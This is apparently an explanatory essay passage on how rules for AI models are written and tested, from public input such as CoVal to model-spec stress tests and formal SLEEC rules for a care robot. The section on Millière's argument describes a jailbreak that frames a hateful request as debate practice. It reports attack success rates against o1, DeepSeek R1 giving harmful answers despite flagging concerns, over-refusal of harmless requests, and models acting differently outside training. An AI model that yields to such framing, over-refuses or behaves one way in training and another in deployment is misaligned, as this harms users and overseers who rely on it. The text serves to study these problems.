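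In medicine, the closest counterpart is *HealthBench*, which OpenAI published in 2025. For this test, 262 doctors helped write criteria, each worth a number of points, for grading answers in 5,000 conversations about health. When criteria conflict, their points determine which counts more, as in any weighted sum. The doctors mostly judged what a good answer contains, so the test provides less information than the legal workshops about when a model should leave the question to a professional.

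### Asking the public about the rules

Collective Constitutional AI was the best-known early attempt to get a model's rules from the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the principles with broad support. In tests, this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on language and mathematics. But people can agree on "respect the user's choices" and "prevent harm" without deciding what to do when the two conflict.

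For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge answers instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree. Each request came with four answers, three that OpenAI generated to represent different opinions and one from its GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the answers, explained their ranking, rated criteria for a good answer, and wrote their own criteria. They had to read English but could write their reasons in their own language.

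The researchers then had GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is an imperfect measure of support for the document. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Having the same model rank the answers without the document would show how much of the agreement came from the model's earlier training.

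The researchers turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the automated process, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that brought the ranking closer to the participants'. In the other process, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher caught subtler points, such as the importance of noticing indirect signs that a user is suicidal, but the automated process could handle far more responses.

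Proposals from both processes then went through internal review. The published comparison of the wording in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, shows what happened to three of them:

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever its topic, including a specific politician or party | Adopted | Clarified the existing rule |
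| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and safeguards |

The adopted change still bans content that exploits the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. OpenAI did not adopt the other two proposed changes, though both had considerable public support, so the public's answers informed the rules but the company made the decision. Its reason was that someone who judges a single political message can't see the effect of sending a million of them. The researchers did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not confirm that the new wording matched what people had meant.

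### When the public's criteria conflict

The criteria that participants wrote are more informative than their rankings. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 requests in *CoVal*. Participants rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context.

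The full version of the dataset keeps such conflicts. An answer's score is the sum of contributions from the criteria it satisfies, divided by the highest achievable score. Each contribution is

average rating × (number of raters)^¼

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 6, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, and nobody else sees it, it contributes 10 × 1 = 10. One person with a strong opinion can count for almost as much as 16 people with a moderate one. If half the raters give a criterion 8 and half give it −8, it contributes nothing, just like a criterion that nobody cares about.

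The shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request and removes those that conflict with them. It is easier to use as a grading standard, but Hitzig and colleagues note that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants. For the request about polygyny, it includes mentioning gender equality but leaves out the religious context and the wish for no commentary.

They tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the requests, with 982 participants, 297 of them new. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The figure for individuals is lower partly because they disagreed with each other, and no single score could reproduce that disagreement. Dropping the minority's criteria hardly changed the accuracy, so a designer who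 looked only at accuracy wouldn't notice that those criteria were missing.

### Putting written rules under stress

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looks for conflicts that the writers of such rules missed. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to favor one legitimate value over another, and collected answers from twelve leading models. They scored how strongly each answer favored each value and used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios, roughly a quarter.

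The researchers also checked the models' answers against OpenAI's published rules. Violations were 5 to 13 times as frequent in the scenarios where models disagreed most. The people who write the rules can therefore use disagreement among models to find the clauses that need work, without reading 300,000 scenarios.

The study found three faults in the written rules, which a medication assistant could share:

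- **Contradiction.** One rule tells the model to respect the resident's decisions and another tells it to prevent harm, with no order between them.
- **Ambiguity.** The model must report "serious" refusals, and two models classify a skipped antibiotic differently.
- **Too little detail.** One model explains the risk of skipping the antibiotic and offers to phone the nurse. Another only advises the resident to see a doctor. Both obey the rules, although one answer is much more useful.

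If engineers translated the rules into a formal language, a checker could find the contradiction. It would miss the ambiguity, because the translation would already have given "serious" a fixed meaning. Testing models on the original wording shows where readers are likely to interpret it differently.

Models can also disagree for reasons other than flaws in the rules. The twelve models came from several companies, which train them on different standards, and the study found consistent differences between model families in the values they favored. Agreement doesn't prove that a rule is good, because models with similar training could all make the same mistake. The researchers built every scenario to force a trade-off, so the one-quarter figure is not an estimate of how often models disagree in ordinary use.

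OpenAI has its own test for routinely checking how well models follow the Model Spec. It has 596 prompts on 225 clauses, fewer than three per clause. Testing every pair of clauses once would take 25,200 prompts (225 × 224 ÷ 2), though many pairs could never conflict.

### Whether models can deliberate about conflicts

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that wording the rules better won't resolve conflicts between them. On his account, training models to be helpful, honest and harmless gives them separate tendencies to respond in certain ways, but no ability to weigh one norm against another. When a request sets helpfulness against harmlessness, the model follows whichever tendency the request's wording triggers most strongly. Someone who wants hateful material can therefore ask for it as practice for a student debate, which makes refusing look unhelpful.

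People face similar tricks. A fraudster who claims to be a colleague with an urgent deadline sets an employee's duty to help against her duty to protect information. Millière thinks people resist better because they can stop and ask which duty matters more in the situation, as Ross described. He concedes that they often fail to do this under pressure. In his view, a model that could really deliberate would have to:

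1. Detect that two norms conflict, even in an unfamiliar situation.
2. Assess how relevant and how strong each norm is there.
3. Resolve the conflict by weighing them on principle.
4. Act on the conclusion.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seem to do the first three. Millière tested DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, and found that it sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning but still gave the harmful answer. In other cases it refused in its final answer after including harmful details in its reasoning. Such failures matter for a care robot because a nurse who reads a sensible explanation may wrongly assume that it determined what the robot did.

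The results for OpenAI's o1 are more mixed. OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment, in which a model first learns to refer to written safety rules in its reasoning, then gets rewards from another model that has access to the rules. The training reduced both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, so the model had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This is some evidence against a purely shallow tendency, because merely strengthening a tendency to refuse should have increased refusals of harmless requests. Yet the most effective attacks in one standard test still succeeded 28% of the time, and on a public testing site attacks succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning first.

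Both reasoning models are now old. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting that successive models followed the Model Spec broadly better, though it attributed a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules. The company still described deliberative alignment as an incomplete solution, because a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. The improvement is evidence that training can make models better at following rules, but it doesn't refute Millière, because a test built from a few representative examples per clause doesn't show how a model behaves when someone designs a conflict to mislead it.

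His evidence also comes mostly from attacks, which differ from a case like a man refusing his tablets. The stress tests are closer to that case, and they also show models resolving conflicts inconsistently, although the rules themselves may cause some of the inconsistency.

Even a model that met all four requirements would need to know what people want it to prioritize. OpenAI argues that capable models couldn't work everything out from "be helpful and safe", because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make. A model might reason perfectly about a refusal of insulin and still give autonomy less weight than the patients do. Designers can write down fewer exceptions for a model that deliberates better, but they still have to ask the nurses and patients what it should prioritize.

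### Ordinary language or formal rules

For the care robot, the choice depends on what the designers most need from a rule:

| | Ordinary language | Formal language such as SLEEC |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | "Promptly" can mean different things to different models | "Within 1 minute" has one meaning, though "distressed" still depends on a sensor |
| Coverage | The model produces some response in every situation, whether or not informants would accept it | Nothing is required where no rule applies, so gaps are easier to find |
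| Auditability | Anyone can read and dispute the rules, but only testing shows how a model applies them | Software can search for conflicts, but a nurse needs help to read the rules |

Designers can easily overestimate how much ordinary-language rules cover, because a model will respond fluently even to a refusal that nobody considered, and its response may look as though it came from a rule. Designers should ask informants to judge a sample of these responses before counting any of them toward coverage.

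An audit of ordinary-language rules also goes out of date sooner. If the designers replace the language model, the new one may interpret the same text differently, so they would have to repeat their tests with every new model. OpenAI found the same weakness in its own research, where the results depended on which model interpreted the Model Spec. A SLEEC rule, by contrast, keeps its meaning as long as the software that interprets it doesn't change.

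A care robot could use both ordinary-language and formal rules. A language model could talk to the man about why he doesn't want his insulin, guided by the nurses' rules and a few decided cases. The enforcer program, with its formal rules, would still have to approve any injection, so a persuasive conversation couldn't remove the ban on using force. But the enforcer would depend on the language model to report that the man had refused. "Not now, maybe after lunch" could count as a refusal, a delay or a request for a reminder, and the designers should ask him which he means.
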